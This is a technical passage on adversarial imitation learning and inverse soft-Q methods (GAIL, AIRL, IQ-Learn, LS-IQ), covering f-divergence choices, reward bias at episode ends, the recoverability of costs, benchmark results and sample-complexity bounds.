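where $f^*$ is the conjugate of $f$. At each pair the cost player then maximises $\rho_\pi c-\rho_{\pi_E}f^*(c)$. Dividing by $\rho_{\pi_E}$ turns this into the conjugate of $f^*$ at the ratio $\rho_\pi/\rho_{\pi_E}$, which is $f$ again. The total is exactly the chosen f-divergence. The function $f(u)=u\log u$ gives $\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\|\rho_{\pi_E})$, $f(u)=-\log u$ gives $\mathrm{KL}(\rho_{\pi_E}\|\rho_\pi)$, and $f(u)=(u-1)^2$ gives the chi-squared distance.

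### Covering or seeking the expert's modes

All these divergences are zero only at the expert's occupancy, but when the learner cannot reach that occupancy, the best policy depends on the divergence. Ke and colleagues tested this on a problem with one state and three actions, equivalent to the racing driver at the obstacle. The expert goes left or right with equal probability. The learner must always go left, always go right, or use a mixed policy that splits evenly between left and right but sometimes goes straight and crashes. The table compares two of these policies, with the mixed one crashing 20% of the time.

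| Learner's policy | KL, expert from learner | KL, learner from expert | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | infinite | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Mixed, 20% crashes | 0.22 | infinite | 0.15 |

Minimising the KL divergence of the expert from the learner, as behavioural cloning does, favours a policy that covers both of the expert's modes, even though it sometimes crashes. Minimising the reverse divergence favours a policy that settles on one side. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is finite for both policies, and in this problem it is lower for the mixed policy whenever the crash probability is below one half. A designer who wants the learner to commit to one safe option therefore cannot rely on it.

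Ke and colleagues also compared Jensen-Shannon with the mode-seeking divergence on simulated robots, using demonstrations with only one mode. The mode-seeking version scored higher on Ant, Hopper and HalfCheetah, and the two were similar on Humanoid, Reacher and Walker2d. Both versions got stuck until the team added the true reward to the training signal with a weight of 0.2, so the comparison doesn't test imitation alone.

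Fu, Luo and Levine's adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) uses the cost $\log D-\log(1-D)$. With the optimal discriminator, this cost equals $\log(\rho_\pi/\rho_{\pi_E})$, and Ghasemipour and colleagues show that AIRL minimises the mode-seeking divergence.

They had more trouble with the covering direction. For $f(u)=-\log u$ the best cost is $-\rho_{\pi_E}/\rho_\pi$, and its average over the learner's visits is always −1. They concluded that this cost gives the policy no training signal, but a policy step holds the cost fixed and compares actions. In the one-state problem, where the expert plays the first action with probability 0.9, a learner at 0.5 would face a cost of −1.8 for the first action and −0.2 for the second, which favours the first.

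The paper's replacement is the reward $-h\,e^{h}$ with $h=\log(\rho_{\pi_E}/\rho_\pi)$. Its average is minus the covering divergence, as intended. But when the reward is held fixed during a policy step, it is −1.06 for the first action and 0.32 for the second, so the learner moves away from the expert. Agents trained with this reward did far better than clones, scoring 6,607 against 82 on Ant with four demonstrations. The training also clipped the discriminator's outputs and used a gradient penalty, and it is unclear whether the agents were minimising the divergence in the paper. This uncertainty weakens the paper's case that the direction of the divergence matters little.

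### The algorithm

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) looks for a saddle point of the discriminator's objective, minus an entropy bonus $\lambda H(\pi)$. It represents the policy and the discriminator as neural networks and repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record its trajectories.
2. Take one gradient step on the discriminator's weights that raises the average of $\log D$ over the learner's pairs plus the average of $\log(1-D)$ over the expert's pairs.
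3. Treat $\log D$ as a fixed cost, estimate the future cost $Q(s,a)$ of each recorded action, and take one trust-region policy step that lowers the expected cost minus the entropy bonus.

The name comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. The generator is trained by backpropagating the second network's gradient through the image. Imitation learning needs reinforcement learning for the third step because the learner's actions affect the states it reaches through the environment's unknown dynamics, so the gradient can't be backpropagated in the same way. The trust region guards against noise in the gradient estimates.

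As with feature matching, holding the cost fixed gives the exact gradient of the divergence if the discriminator is at its best response to the current policy. In practice, the discriminator takes only one step per iteration and lags behind the policy.

### Runs that end early

Because $\psi_{\mathrm{GA}}$ allows only negative costs, the learner's reward, $-\log D$, is always positive. In theory this is harmless, because adding a constant to all costs changes nothing. But many simulated tasks stop when a robot falls or reaches its goal, and the usual code adds no reward after that, so the state after the end has a cost of zero, the highest that $\psi_{\mathrm{GA}}$ allows, whatever the expert did.

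*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) illustrates the problem with an ideal discriminator that gives a reward of $R$ for the expert's action and zero for any other. Suppose the expert reaches its goal in three steps and the discount factor is 0.9. Copying the expert gives a discounted return of $2.71R$. Taking the expert's first step, stepping back, and repeating this forever gives $5.26R$, so an agent that maximises return never finishes the task.

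Some implementations use the cost $-\log(1-D)$ instead, which is always positive and gives a stronger signal early in training. If the discriminator gives two of the learner's pairs values of 0.99 and 0.999, their costs differ by only 0.009 under $\log D$, but by 2.3 under $-\log(1-D)$. However, because every step now adds to the total cost, a walking robot may learn to fall over quickly to end the episode. According to *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), AIRL's cost can also encourage this early in training, when the discriminator easily recognises the learner and most of its costs are positive.

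*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* treats the end of a run as a state of its own and learns a reward for it. This brings the implementation back in line with the theory, where the occupancy measure includes whatever follows the end.

### The 2016 experiments

Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with behavioural cloning, feature matching with weights in a ball, and the simplex variant on nine simulated control tasks. The experts were trained by reinforcement learning on the true cost. All methods trained the same policy network, with two hidden layers of 100 units. Cloning used no interaction with the environment, while the other three methods had equal amounts, ranging from 1.5 million state-action pairs for the smallest tasks to 75 million for Humanoid. The table gives average scores with the smallest dataset for each of the six larger tasks.

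| Task and number of demonstrations | Cloning | Feature matching | Simplex variant | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 4 | −494 | 734 | 1,008 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Hopper, 4 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,065 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Walker, 4 | 32 | 3,648 | 4,946 | 4,878 | 6,717 |
| Ant, 4 | 1,612 | −2,053 | −5,744 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid, 80 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Reacher, 4 | −11.0 | – | – | −67.2 | −4.1 |

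On Ant, even with 25 demonstrations, feature matching scored −5,122 and the simplex variant −3,271, far below the score of about −70 for a policy that acts at random. This suggests that the problem was the restricted class of costs rather than a shortage of demonstrations. Both methods did well on Hopper, which shows how much they depend on how well the features suit the task.

Cloning improved with more data on most tasks. On Ant, it scored 3,236 with 25 demonstrations, compared with 4,133 for GAIL. On Humanoid, it scored 5,661 even with 240 demonstrations, while GAIL scored above 10,000 at every dataset size.

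Reacher is the clear exception. With four demonstrations, GAIL's average score was worse than the random policy's −43, although the scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 89. With 11 demonstrations GAIL and cloning were about level, and with 18 cloning was ahead again. Ho and Ermon report the result without explaining it. One plausible reason is that the target moves to a new random position in every run, and the observation includes that position. A discriminator can therefore recognise the expert data by the four target positions in the demonstrations, which the learner cannot reproduce, just as it cannot choose which room action A leads to. Cloning has to learn only how the arm moves for a given target, and Reacher's runs are short, so cloning's errors have little time to accumulate.

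Among the three small classic tasks (Cartpole, Acrobot and Mountain Car), several methods reached the maximum score on Cartpole, and feature matching scored slightly higher than GAIL on Mountain Car with 1, 4 and 10 demonstrations and on Acrobot with 10. Ho and Ermon's statement that GAIL always beat the other methods on these tasks is therefore slightly too strong, though feature matching's leads are far smaller than the spread between runs.

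The results have two weaknesses. For the five largest tasks, the averages appear to cover 50 runs of a single trained policy, so they do not show how much performance depends on luck in training. It seems to depend a lot, since cloning scored 5,947 on Walker with 11 demonstrations but 1,264 with 18. The second weakness is that the reward is positive. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* argues that any strictly positive reward is often enough for a learner to solve tasks that end when it falls, so it is hard to attribute the results to the discriminator.

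That objection applies to Cartpole, Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, but not to HalfCheetah, where every run lasts the full number of steps and GAIL scored more than four times as much as the next best method. In Acrobot and Mountain Car, a run ends on success, so a positive reward encourages the learner to delay success. GAIL still came close to the expert's performance there with a single demonstration.

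### Conditions for exact imitation

Ho and Ermon state that GAIL, unlike the feature methods, can imitate expert policies exactly. This is true of the minimiser of $J$ if the learner knows the expert's true occupancy, the discriminator can represent every function, both players optimise fully, and there is no entropy bonus. In their HalfCheetah experiment with 25 demonstrations, GAIL averaged 4,840, with a standard deviation of 95, against the expert's 4,463. A learner with the expert's occupancy would have the same average score as the expert, so the trained agent did not imitate the expert exactly, although the mismatch was harmless because it scored higher.

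A small divergence also gives only a weak guarantee on the imitation gap. Pinsker's inequality, which bounds total variation by the square root of a Kullback-Leibler divergence, gives $\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{J}$. If true costs lie between 0 and 1, the imitation gap is then at most $\sqrt{J}/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount of 0.99 and a divergence of 0.01, the bound still allows a gap of 10 out of a maximum of 100. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) proves a bound of this form, linear in the effective horizon, for several f-divergences.

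The discriminator must be rich, but this causes a problem when the expert data are recordings. In a continuous space, the learner almost never reproduces a recorded pair exactly. A discriminator that can represent every function will therefore separate the two datasets perfectly, assigning 0 to each recorded pair and 1 to everything the learner does. The divergence is then at its maximum for every policy, and the learner's costs are all close to zero, so it cannot use them to improve.

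A weaker discriminator avoids this by giving similar values to nearby pairs, but the learner then minimises a different quantity, which Xu and colleagues call a neural network distance. If the discriminator is too weak, this distance misses real differences. In their extreme case, a discriminator that can output only constants makes every policy look perfect. In their experiments on three simulated robots, gradient penalty weights of 0.1 and 1 gave better policies than weights of 0 and 10, which fits this trade-off.

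Entropy rules out exact imitation even with unlimited data. Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024), in *C-GAIL*, describe training as a system of differential equations and ask whether it can rest where the policy equals the expert's and $D$ is ½ everywhere. The discriminator can rest there, but the entropy bonus keeps pushing the policy towards randomness. In the one-state problem, the minimiser of $J-\lambda H$ satisfies

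$$(1+\lambda)\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\log\frac{p+0.9}{1.1-p}.$$

The learner's probability $p$ is 0.65 at $\lambda=1$, 0.86 at $\lambda=0.1$ and 0.896 at $\lambda=0.01$. This effect is negligible at the weights that Ho and Ermon used.

With $\lambda=0$ the expert's policy is a fixed point of training, but training may not reach it. The policy and the discriminator each update in response to the other, and they can oscillate around the solution. Luo and colleagues observe such oscillations in GAIL's training curves and add a term that pulls the discriminator's output towards ½. They prove that training with a version of this term converges if it starts close enough to the solution, though only for a simplified one-step problem. On five simulated robots with four demonstrations each, the term made training faster and steadier.

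### The two rooms with a discriminator

In the two-room example, $J$ has its minimum at $q=0$ when computed from the expert's true occupancy, as the claim of exact imitation requires. When $J$ is computed from the ten demonstrations, the minimum is at about $q=0.042$.

The discriminator's costs explain this number. If the learner always plays A, the cost of A is −0.69. The expert never played B, so B has a cost of zero, 0.69 more than A. Because the recordings contain more time in the right room, each step there has a cost 0.20 lower than a step in the left room. Playing B adds 4.5 discounted steps in the right room on average, which reduces the cost by 0.90. This is more than the extra 0.69, so B is worth playing. As $q$ rises, the learner spends more time in the right room and the reduction shrinks, until it equals the extra cost of B at $q=0.042$.

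Other divergences set a different price on the action that the expert never took:

| Quantity minimised, without entropy | Learner's $q$ |
|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.2 |
| KL, recordings from learner | 0.08 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.04 |
| Hellinger | 0 |
| KL, learner from recordings | 0 |

Under the Hellinger distance, B's cost is 1 higher than A's, which is slightly more than the saving of 0.90. Under the mode-seeking divergence in the last row, any use of B has an infinite penalty. This correctly rules out B here, but, like exact matching, it also rules out actions that are missing from the sample only by chance.

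If the true cost of each step in the right room is 1, the Jensen-Shannon learner's imitation gap is 0.19, compared with 0.9 for total variation. An entropy bonus increases $q$ to 0.09 at $\lambda=0.1$ and to 0.25 at $\lambda=1$.

With Jensen-Shannon, the learner also ignores small imbalances. It starts to play B only if more than 57.7% of the demonstrations end in the right room. That happens by chance 38% of the time with ten demonstrations, 7% with 100, and less than once in a million with 1,000. With total variation, there is no such threshold at this discount, and the learner copies any excess in full.

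This protection comes from the recorded actions. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2019) applies $\psi_{\mathrm{GA}}$ to demonstrations that show only states, such as videos. Its cost depends on a state and the next state, so the discriminator compares transitions instead of state-action pairs. In the two-room example, the transitions don't reveal that the expert never played B. They include four moves from the start to the left room and six to the right, followed by time in those rooms, and a learner with $q=0.2$ reproduces these frequencies exactly. The divergence is then zero, so the learner copies the whole sampling error.

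## A squared penalty on the cost

GAIL trains a policy and a discriminator against each other, and the two can oscillate without settling. Inverse soft-Q learning (IQ-Learn), the best-known method with a squared penalty on the cost, trains a single function that determines both the cost and the policy. Its penalty is the expert-averaged one from the earlier one-state problem, $\psi(c)=\alpha\sum\rho_{\pi_E}c^2$. Maximising separately at each state-action pair, as before, gives the best cost and the conjugate:

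$$c^*=\frac{1}{2\alpha}\Big(\frac{\rho_\pi}{\rho_{\pi_E}}-1\Big),\qquad \psi^*(\rho_\pi-\rho_{\pi_E})=\frac{1}{4\alpha}\sum_{s,a}\frac{(\rho_\pi-\rho_{\pi_E})^2}{\rho_{\pi_E}}.$$

The sum is the chi-squared distance. The cost is $1/(2\alpha)$ for a pair that the learner visits twice as often as the expert. It has no upper bound, and its minimum is $-1/(2\alpha)$, reached when the learner never visits the pair.

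Here $\alpha$ always multiplies the squared cost, so a larger $\alpha$ means smaller costs and looser matching. Garg and colleagues, who introduced IQ-Learn, use the inverse convention in their training objective, where a setting of 2 corresponds to a weight of 0.125 here.

### Action values in place of costs

IQ-Learn searches over the action value $Q$. As in the section on cloning, each $Q$ determines the values $V(s)=-\log\sum_a e^{-Q(s,a)}$, the policy $\pi(a\mid s)=e^{V(s)-Q(s,a)}$ and the cost $c(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$.

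This change of variables is one-to-one, because each cost also has exactly one $Q$. Repeatedly replacing any starting $Q$ with $c+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$ converges to it. If two candidates differ by at most $\delta$ at every state-action pair, their values $V$ also differ by at most $\delta$, so one replacement reduces the difference to at most $\gamma\delta$. Since $\gamma<1$, the difference shrinks to zero with repetition, and all starting points lead to the same $Q$.

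Because $e^{V-Q}$ is the best response to the cost that $Q$ determines, the game reduces to the same single maximisation as before:

$$\max_Q\; J(Q)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[V(s_0)]-\sum_{s,a}\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\,\big(c(s,a)+\alpha\,c(s,a)^2\big).$$

Here, updating $Q$ changes both the cost and its best policy at once, whereas in GAIL reinforcement learning must update the policy after the cost changes.

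Garg and colleagues prove that this objective is concave, which would rule out local maxima, but their proof needs a condition that the squared penalty meets only for some values of the cost. Since $V$ is concave in $Q$, the cost $c=Q-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$ is convex in $Q$. The term $-(c+\alpha c^2)$ is therefore guaranteed to be concave in $Q$ only where it decreases as $c$ rises, which is where $c$ is above $-1/(2\alpha)$.

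Below that level the objective can fail to be concave, as the one-state problem shows. Take $\alpha=1$, $\gamma=0.9$ and an expert that plays the first action nine times in ten. The objective is −3.69 at action values of $(-29,-31)$ and −8.45 at $(-31,-29)$. If it were concave, its value at the midpoint, $(-30,-30)$, would be at least the average of the two, −6.07, but it is −6.34. This does little harm, because the best cost is never below $-1/(2\alpha)$, so the solution lies outside the region where concavity can fail. An appendix of the paper extends the saddle-point result to penalties of this kind.

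With continuous actions, the sum inside $V$ becomes an integral with no simple formula. The method therefore needs a second network for the policy, trained with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Each update moves this network towards $e^{V-Q}$. Garg and colleagues contrast this with an adversarial update, which follows the local slope of the objective and can move the policy away from $e^{V-Q}$ where the objective is badly behaved.

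Their implementation also changes how it estimates the first term of $J$. Training on starting states alone made $V$ overfit there, so they use the flow equations to replace this term with the average of $V(s)-\gamma V(s')$ over stored transitions, half from the learner and half from the expert. (Using expert transitions alone gives the offline form that reduces to cloning plus a squared term.)

### Results with one demonstration

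In 2021, Garg and colleagues tested IQ-Learn on five simulated robots, with one full-length demonstration for each. The table gives average scores. ValueDICE, an off-policy method from Kostrikov and colleagues, also learns action values but updates its policy adversarially.

| Task | GAIL | Discriminator-Actor-Critic | ValueDICE | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,305 | 3,312 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
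| HalfCheetah | 3,080 | 4,081 | 3,836 | 5,077 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 4,014 | 4,108 | 3,843 | 5,134 | 5,275 |
| Ant | 2,299 | 1,438 | 1,806 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 233 | 381 | 645 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

Humanoid has by far the largest gap. A random policy scores 123, so GAIL had barely learned anything, and even with ten demonstrations it scored only 372. Ho and Ermon's GAIL had matched its expert on a Humanoid task, but with at least 80 demonstrations and 75 million state-action pairs of training. The table therefore shows how the methods perform with very little data, and it may understate what a carefully tuned GAIL could do.

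With 20 demonstrations, IQ-Learn came close to the expert's score on most Atari games. It scored 19 on Pong against the expert's 21, and 320 on Breakout against 376. It beat the expert on Qbert, with 12,940 against 11,496. Its weakest result was on BeamRider, with 3,025 against 4,295.

A small test shows how online IQ-Learn uses the environment. One action leads to either of two states with equal probability, and the only demonstration never visits the second. From that state, the right action takes the agent back to the expert's path. Over 100 steps, online IQ-Learn earned the maximum reward of 100, while a policy trained by behavioural cloning averaged 54 because nothing in its training favoured the right action in the unvisited state.

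It is less clear how much of this success comes from the chi-squared distance. On LunarLander, a simulated landing task, with one demonstration and ten random seeds, the Jensen-Shannon, Hellinger and chi-squared versions performed about equally well. A Kullback-Leibler version did worse, but rewriting the same divergence in another form largely closed the gap. The team preferred chi-squared partly because its rewards are easier to interpret. They found total variation less effective and the Wasserstein distance harder to stabilise on complex tasks.

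The derivation penalises costs only at pairs in the expert data, but in the continuous control experiments the team also penalised them on the learner's data because this made training more stable.

### Pairs that are missing from the expert data

The expert-averaged penalty does not penalise costs at state-action pairs the expert never visits. If the learner ever visits such a pair, the cost player can raise the cost there without limit, so the best cost and the divergence are both infinite. Pairs the expert rarely visits cause a milder version of this problem.

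Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, analysed the penalty that the IQ-Learn experiments had used in practice, which averages the squared cost over both agents' data. With equal weights,

$$\psi(c)=\frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_{\pi_E}+\rho_\pi\big)\,c^2.$$

(They write $c$ for the penalty weight and use $\alpha$ for the expert's share of the mixture, a third meaning of the letter.) The same calculation as before gives

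$$c^*=\frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{\rho_\pi-\rho_{\pi_E}}{\rho_\pi+\rho_{\pi_E}},\qquad \psi^*=\frac{1}{2\alpha}\sum_{s,a}\frac{(\rho_\pi-\rho_{\pi_E})^2}{\rho_\pi+\rho_{\pi_E}}.$$

The fraction in the cost lies between −1 and 1, so costs lie between $-1/\alpha$ and $1/\alpha$. The conjugate is at most $1/\alpha$ and, up to a constant, is the chi-squared distance between the expert and an equal mixture of the expert and the learner.

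The table compares the two penalties at $\alpha=1$, for a pair where the learner spends a tenth of its time.

| Expert's frequency | Cost, expert data only | Cost, both agents' data | Added to $\psi^*$, expert data only | Added to $\psi^*$, both agents' data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.037 |
| 0.001 | 49.5 | 0.98 | 2.45 | 0.049 |
| 0 | infinite | 1 | infinite | 0.05 |

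When the expert's frequency falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the expert-only cost rises elevenfold, while the mixture's cost hardly changes. With only a few recordings, the difference between those two frequencies may be due to chance, so a network trained with the expert-only penalty has to fit large, unreliable targets.

In a continuous space, the divergence is informative only if the cost network, like GAIL's discriminator, gives similar values to similar state-action pairs. If the cost could take any value at each pair, the expert-only divergence would be infinite for nearly every policy, and the mixture divergence, though bounded, would equal $1/\alpha$ for nearly every policy.

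### Matching as regression

With the mixture penalty, the cost player's objective is a sum of squares in disguise. Completing the square gives

$$\sum_{s,a}(\rho_\pi-\rho_{\pi_E})\,c-\psi(c)=\frac1\alpha-\frac{\alpha}{2}\Big[\sum_{s,a}\rho_{\pi_E}\Big(c+\frac1\alpha\Big)^2+\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi\Big(c-\frac1\alpha\Big)^2\Big].$$

The cost player therefore fits a regression with a target of $-1/\alpha$ on expert data and $1/\alpha$ on learner data. If the expert and the learner visit a state-action pair equally often, the best fit for that pair is zero, halfway between the targets.

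Substituting $Q-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$ for the cost turns each square into a squared Bellman error, the quantity that ordinary Q-learning minimises, so imitation becomes reinforcement learning with a fixed cost for each agent's data. SQIL, an earlier method, used fixed rewards of 1 for the expert and 0 for the learner without deriving them from a divergence. Al-Hafez and colleagues show that the mixture penalty leads to a very similar method, but the learner's reward must be negative.

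Fixed targets make the scale of $Q$ predictable. With $\alpha=0.5$ and a discount of 0.99, the costs are −2 and 2, so $Q$ without its entropy part must lie between −200 and 200. LS-IQ clips its training targets to this range. It also replaces the target for expert pairs with the lower bound, −200, as if every later step also had a cost of −2. This heuristic biases the result, and LS-IQ justifies it mainly by its effect on performance.

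The mixture penalty also changes the policy's problem, since the penalty itself now depends on where the learner goes. For a fixed cost, the learner minimises the average of $c-\frac{\alpha}{2}c^2$ minus its entropy bonus. IQ-Learn's policy update ignores the squared part. To correct this, Al-Hafez and colleagues train an additional network, which they call a regularisation critic, to predict the future sum of squared costs. (Zhou and colleagues handle the same term by adding it to the reward, as part of a 2026 proof of fast learning rates.)

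LS-IQ also differs from IQ-Learn in how it treats the end of a run. IQ-Learn gives the state after the end a value of zero, which causes the bias described for GAIL. LS-IQ gives that state the fixed cost of the agent that reached it, at every step forever, so a learner that falls over incurs a cost of 2 per step, or 200 in total.

Al-Hafez and colleagues compared LS-IQ with GAIL, IQ-Learn, SQIL and another adversarial method on six simulated robots, including a model of the Atlas humanoid with ten active joints. On the five standard robots, they used 1, 5, 10 and 25 demonstrations from experts whose scores ranged from 3,300 on Hopper to 12,329 on HalfCheetah. LS-IQ's score curves matched or beat those of the other methods. The version of IQ-Learn that estimates its objective directly did poorly on Atlas, Walker2d and Hopper, where runs are more likely to end early.

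A test on Humanoid separated the effects of some of the changes. With clipping and the new treatment of episode endings, the learned cost of an action that ends the episode approached 200, as it should, and the learner mastered the task. With clipping alone, that cost averaged between 2 and 6, and some training runs failed because falling looked no worse than continuing. With neither, $Q$ grew far outside its range and scores varied widely between training runs.

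These results favour LS-IQ as a whole, but they don't isolate the effect of the mixture penalty, which IQ-Learn's code already used. The fixed target for expert data improved performance significantly, while the additional critics made little difference.

### The two rooms with squared penalties

With the same ten demonstrations and no entropy term yet, the learner always plays A under the expert-only penalty, because any use of B adds $(0.1q)^2/0$ to the sum and makes the divergence infinite unless $q=0$. At $q=0$, the mismatch in the rooms leaves a chi-squared distance of 0.0375, which no policy can reduce without playing B.

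The recovered cost at $\alpha=1$ is 0.125 for each step in the left room and −0.083 in the right. Playing B adds 4.5 discounted steps in the right room on average, which would lower the total cost by 0.94. The cost of B must therefore be at least 0.94 to keep the learner playing A, but the penalty doesn't determine it beyond that, because the expert never played B. With an entropy term, the cost of B again grows without limit.

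$q=0$ is correct here, but like exact matching, this penalty would also rule out an action that is missing from the data only by chance.

Under the mixture penalty, the quantity to minimise is proportional to

$$\frac{(0.1q)^2}{0.2-0.1q}+0.1q+\frac{(0.09-0.45q)^2}{0.81-0.45q}+\frac{(0.09-0.45q)^2}{0.99+0.45q}.$$

The terms belong to A, B, the left room and the right room. The sum is 0.0182 at $q=0$ and has its minimum, 0.0149, at $q=0.081$. The costs at $q=0$, again with $\alpha=1$, explain why the learner leaves A:

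| | A | B | Left, per step | Right, per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost $c$ | 0 | 1 | 0.111 | −0.091 |
| Policy's effective cost, $c-\frac12c^2$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.105 | −0.095 |

The cost of B here is the value it takes as soon as the learner plays B at all. B's effective cost is 0.5 higher than A's at the start and $4.5\times0.2=0.90$ lower in the rooms, so B is worth playing until $q$ reaches 0.081. If the true cost of each step in the right room is 1, the imitation gap is 0.36, about twice GAIL's.

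A learner that ignored the squared part, as IQ-Learn's policy update does, would use the first row instead. B would then add 1 to the learner's cost and remove only 0.91, so the learner would stay at $q=0$. This update gives the better policy here only by luck, because if seven of the ten demonstrations had ended in the right room, B would have removed 1.88 and the learner would have played B too.

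### Whether the recovered cost is the true one

IQ-Learn and LS-IQ both return a cost as well as a policy, but the squared penalty makes that cost look better determined than it is by the behaviour alone. Kang shows this for IQ-Learn by adding an arbitrary function of the state, $\eta(s)$, to $Q$. This shifts all actions in a state by the same amount, so the policy stays the same. The cost changes by the shaping term from the discussion of exact matching, and the average of this term over the expert's occupancy cancels the change in the starting-state term of $J$. Only the squared penalty therefore distinguishes between the shaped costs, and it selects whichever is smallest on the expert's data.

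Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, define their target by this preference. Among all rewards that explain a given stochastic expert, they choose the one with the smallest average square over the states and actions the expert visits in the long run. Exactly one reward meets this description, so an algorithm's estimate can be compared with it. They prove error bounds for a method that first clones the expert's policy and then computes the reward. They call this reward a canonical representative. It need not be the true reward, and they state explicitly that choosing it doesn't remove the ambiguity.

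The two rooms show how far apart they can be. Suppose each step in the right room really costs 1 and everything else is free. With an entropy weight of 1, the best policy plays B with probability 0.011. Give the learner this expert's exact occupancy and let the penalty weight approach zero, so that the learner matches the expert and the penalty serves only to choose among costs that explain it. Minimising the average squared cost then gives:

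| | Playing A | Playing B | Left, per step | Right, per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Smallest cost on expert data | −0.05 | 4.05 | −0.05 | 0.04 |

The expert spends nearly half its time in the right room, so a high cost there would add a lot to the penalty. It almost never plays B, so a high cost on B adds little. The recovered cost therefore explains the expert's behaviour mostly by the action rather than the room. In the original building, the true and recovered costs lead to the same policy. If the doors moved so that B always led left, an agent would play B 99% of the time under the true cost but only 2% of the time under the recovered cost.

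Garg and colleagues report results that appear more favourable. IQ-Learn's rewards had correlations with the true ones of 0.99 on Hopper and Cartpole, 0.92 on LunarLander, 0.86 on HalfCheetah and 0.67 on Pong. On Hopper, GAIL's rewards reached 0.90 and SQIL's 0.72. But the Hopper comparison used total rewards over whole episodes, where shaping terms from neighbouring steps mostly cancel. A high correlation there shows that the reward ranks episodes well in the original environment, but it is only weak evidence about which of the equivalent rewards the method found. Garg and colleagues also list as a limitation that IQ-Learn's rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, which prevents simple reuse elsewhere.

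Random transitions distort the choice further. A recording contains only one next state for each action, so squaring $Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$ overestimates the squared cost on average. The excess is $\gamma^2$ times the variance of $V(s')$, by a calculation that Kang gives for Bellman errors in general, and more recordings would not remove it. Under the true cost in the example, the right room has a value of 10 and the left room a value of 0. The variance after A is 25, so the estimate for A is 20.25 too high, although A's true cost is 0. The penalty therefore also favours costs that give the two rooms similar values.

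Identifying the true cost requires information from outside the demonstrations. Kang describes a classical solution from econometrics, due to Magnac and Thesmar, in which the analyst already knows the reward of one action in every state. In a well-known study of when to replace bus engines, for instance, the analyst knows the price of a new engine. The known rewards, together with the expert's policy and the transition probabilities, determine every other reward. Each of the two rooms has only one action, so the analyst would have to know the cost of being in each room as well as the cost of A. The analyst could then work out the cost of B from the expert's choices, which reveal only that B is 4.5 worse than A, counting everything that follows.

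## How many demonstrations each method needs

The number of demonstrations a method needs in an experiment depends on the task, the tuning and the code. Theorists have studied the narrower question of how large the imitation gap can still be after $N$ demonstrations in the hardest problem of a given size.

Suppose every run has $H$ steps with no discount, and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, so the imitation gap is at most $H$. (In this section $H$ is the horizon, not the entropy.) The environment has a finite set $\mathcal{S}$ of states. Suppose for now that the expert never randomises, but may act differently in the same state at different steps. We then can't infer anything about its choice in a state at step 4 from a recording of its choice there at step 3.

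### Cloning and unrecorded states

A clone copies the expert's recorded choices, so at any step it can go wrong only in a state that no recording reached at that step. If the expert is in a given state at that step with probability $p$, all $N$ recordings miss it with probability $(1-p)^N$. The state therefore adds $p(1-p)^N$ to the chance that a new run reaches an unrecorded state. This product never exceeds about $0.37/N$, because the recordings almost always include common states and a new run seldom reaches rare ones.

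Summing over the states bounds the chance of reaching an unrecorded state by $0.37|\mathcal{S}|/N$ at each step, and by $0.37|\mathcal{S}|H/N$ over a whole run. Until the clone reaches such a state, it acts exactly as the expert would. After that it may lose every remaining reward, up to $H$, so the average gap in reward is at most of order $|\mathcal{S}|H^2/N$. One factor of $H$ comes from the number of steps at which the clone can first reach an unrecorded state, and the other from the rewards it can lose afterwards.

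*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) proves this bound and shows that no method that learns only from recordings can beat it by more than a constant factor. The paper's hardest case resembles the earlier pit example. Many states each have probability $1/(N+1)$, so the recordings miss any given one more than a third of the time. Any wrong action leads to a pit with no reward.

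The same limit applies to a learner that can act in the environment for $N$ runs and ask the expert for advice at every step. The expert's advice is useless in the pit, so the learner gets the most information by following the expert throughout, which gives it $N$ ordinary demonstrations.

Ross and Bagnell published an example of quadratic growth in 2010, but it assumes a learner that errs at a fixed rate. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that a clone makes no errors in that example after a single demonstration.

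### Matching and sampling noise

In the game with bounded costs, the learner minimises the total variation distance between its frequencies and the recorded ones. The expert's policy is one of the learner's options, so the learner ends up at least as close to the recordings as the expert is. By the triangle inequality, the learner's distance from the expert is at most twice the recordings' distance from the expert.

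With $|\mathcal{S}|$ possible states, the frequencies in $N$ samples differ from the true ones by about $\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}|/N}$ in total variation. The learner can lose that much reward at each step, so the gap is at most of order $H\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}|/N}$. This bound grows linearly with the horizon, more slowly than cloning's. But a hundred times as many demonstrations would reduce it only tenfold, compared with a hundredfold for cloning's.

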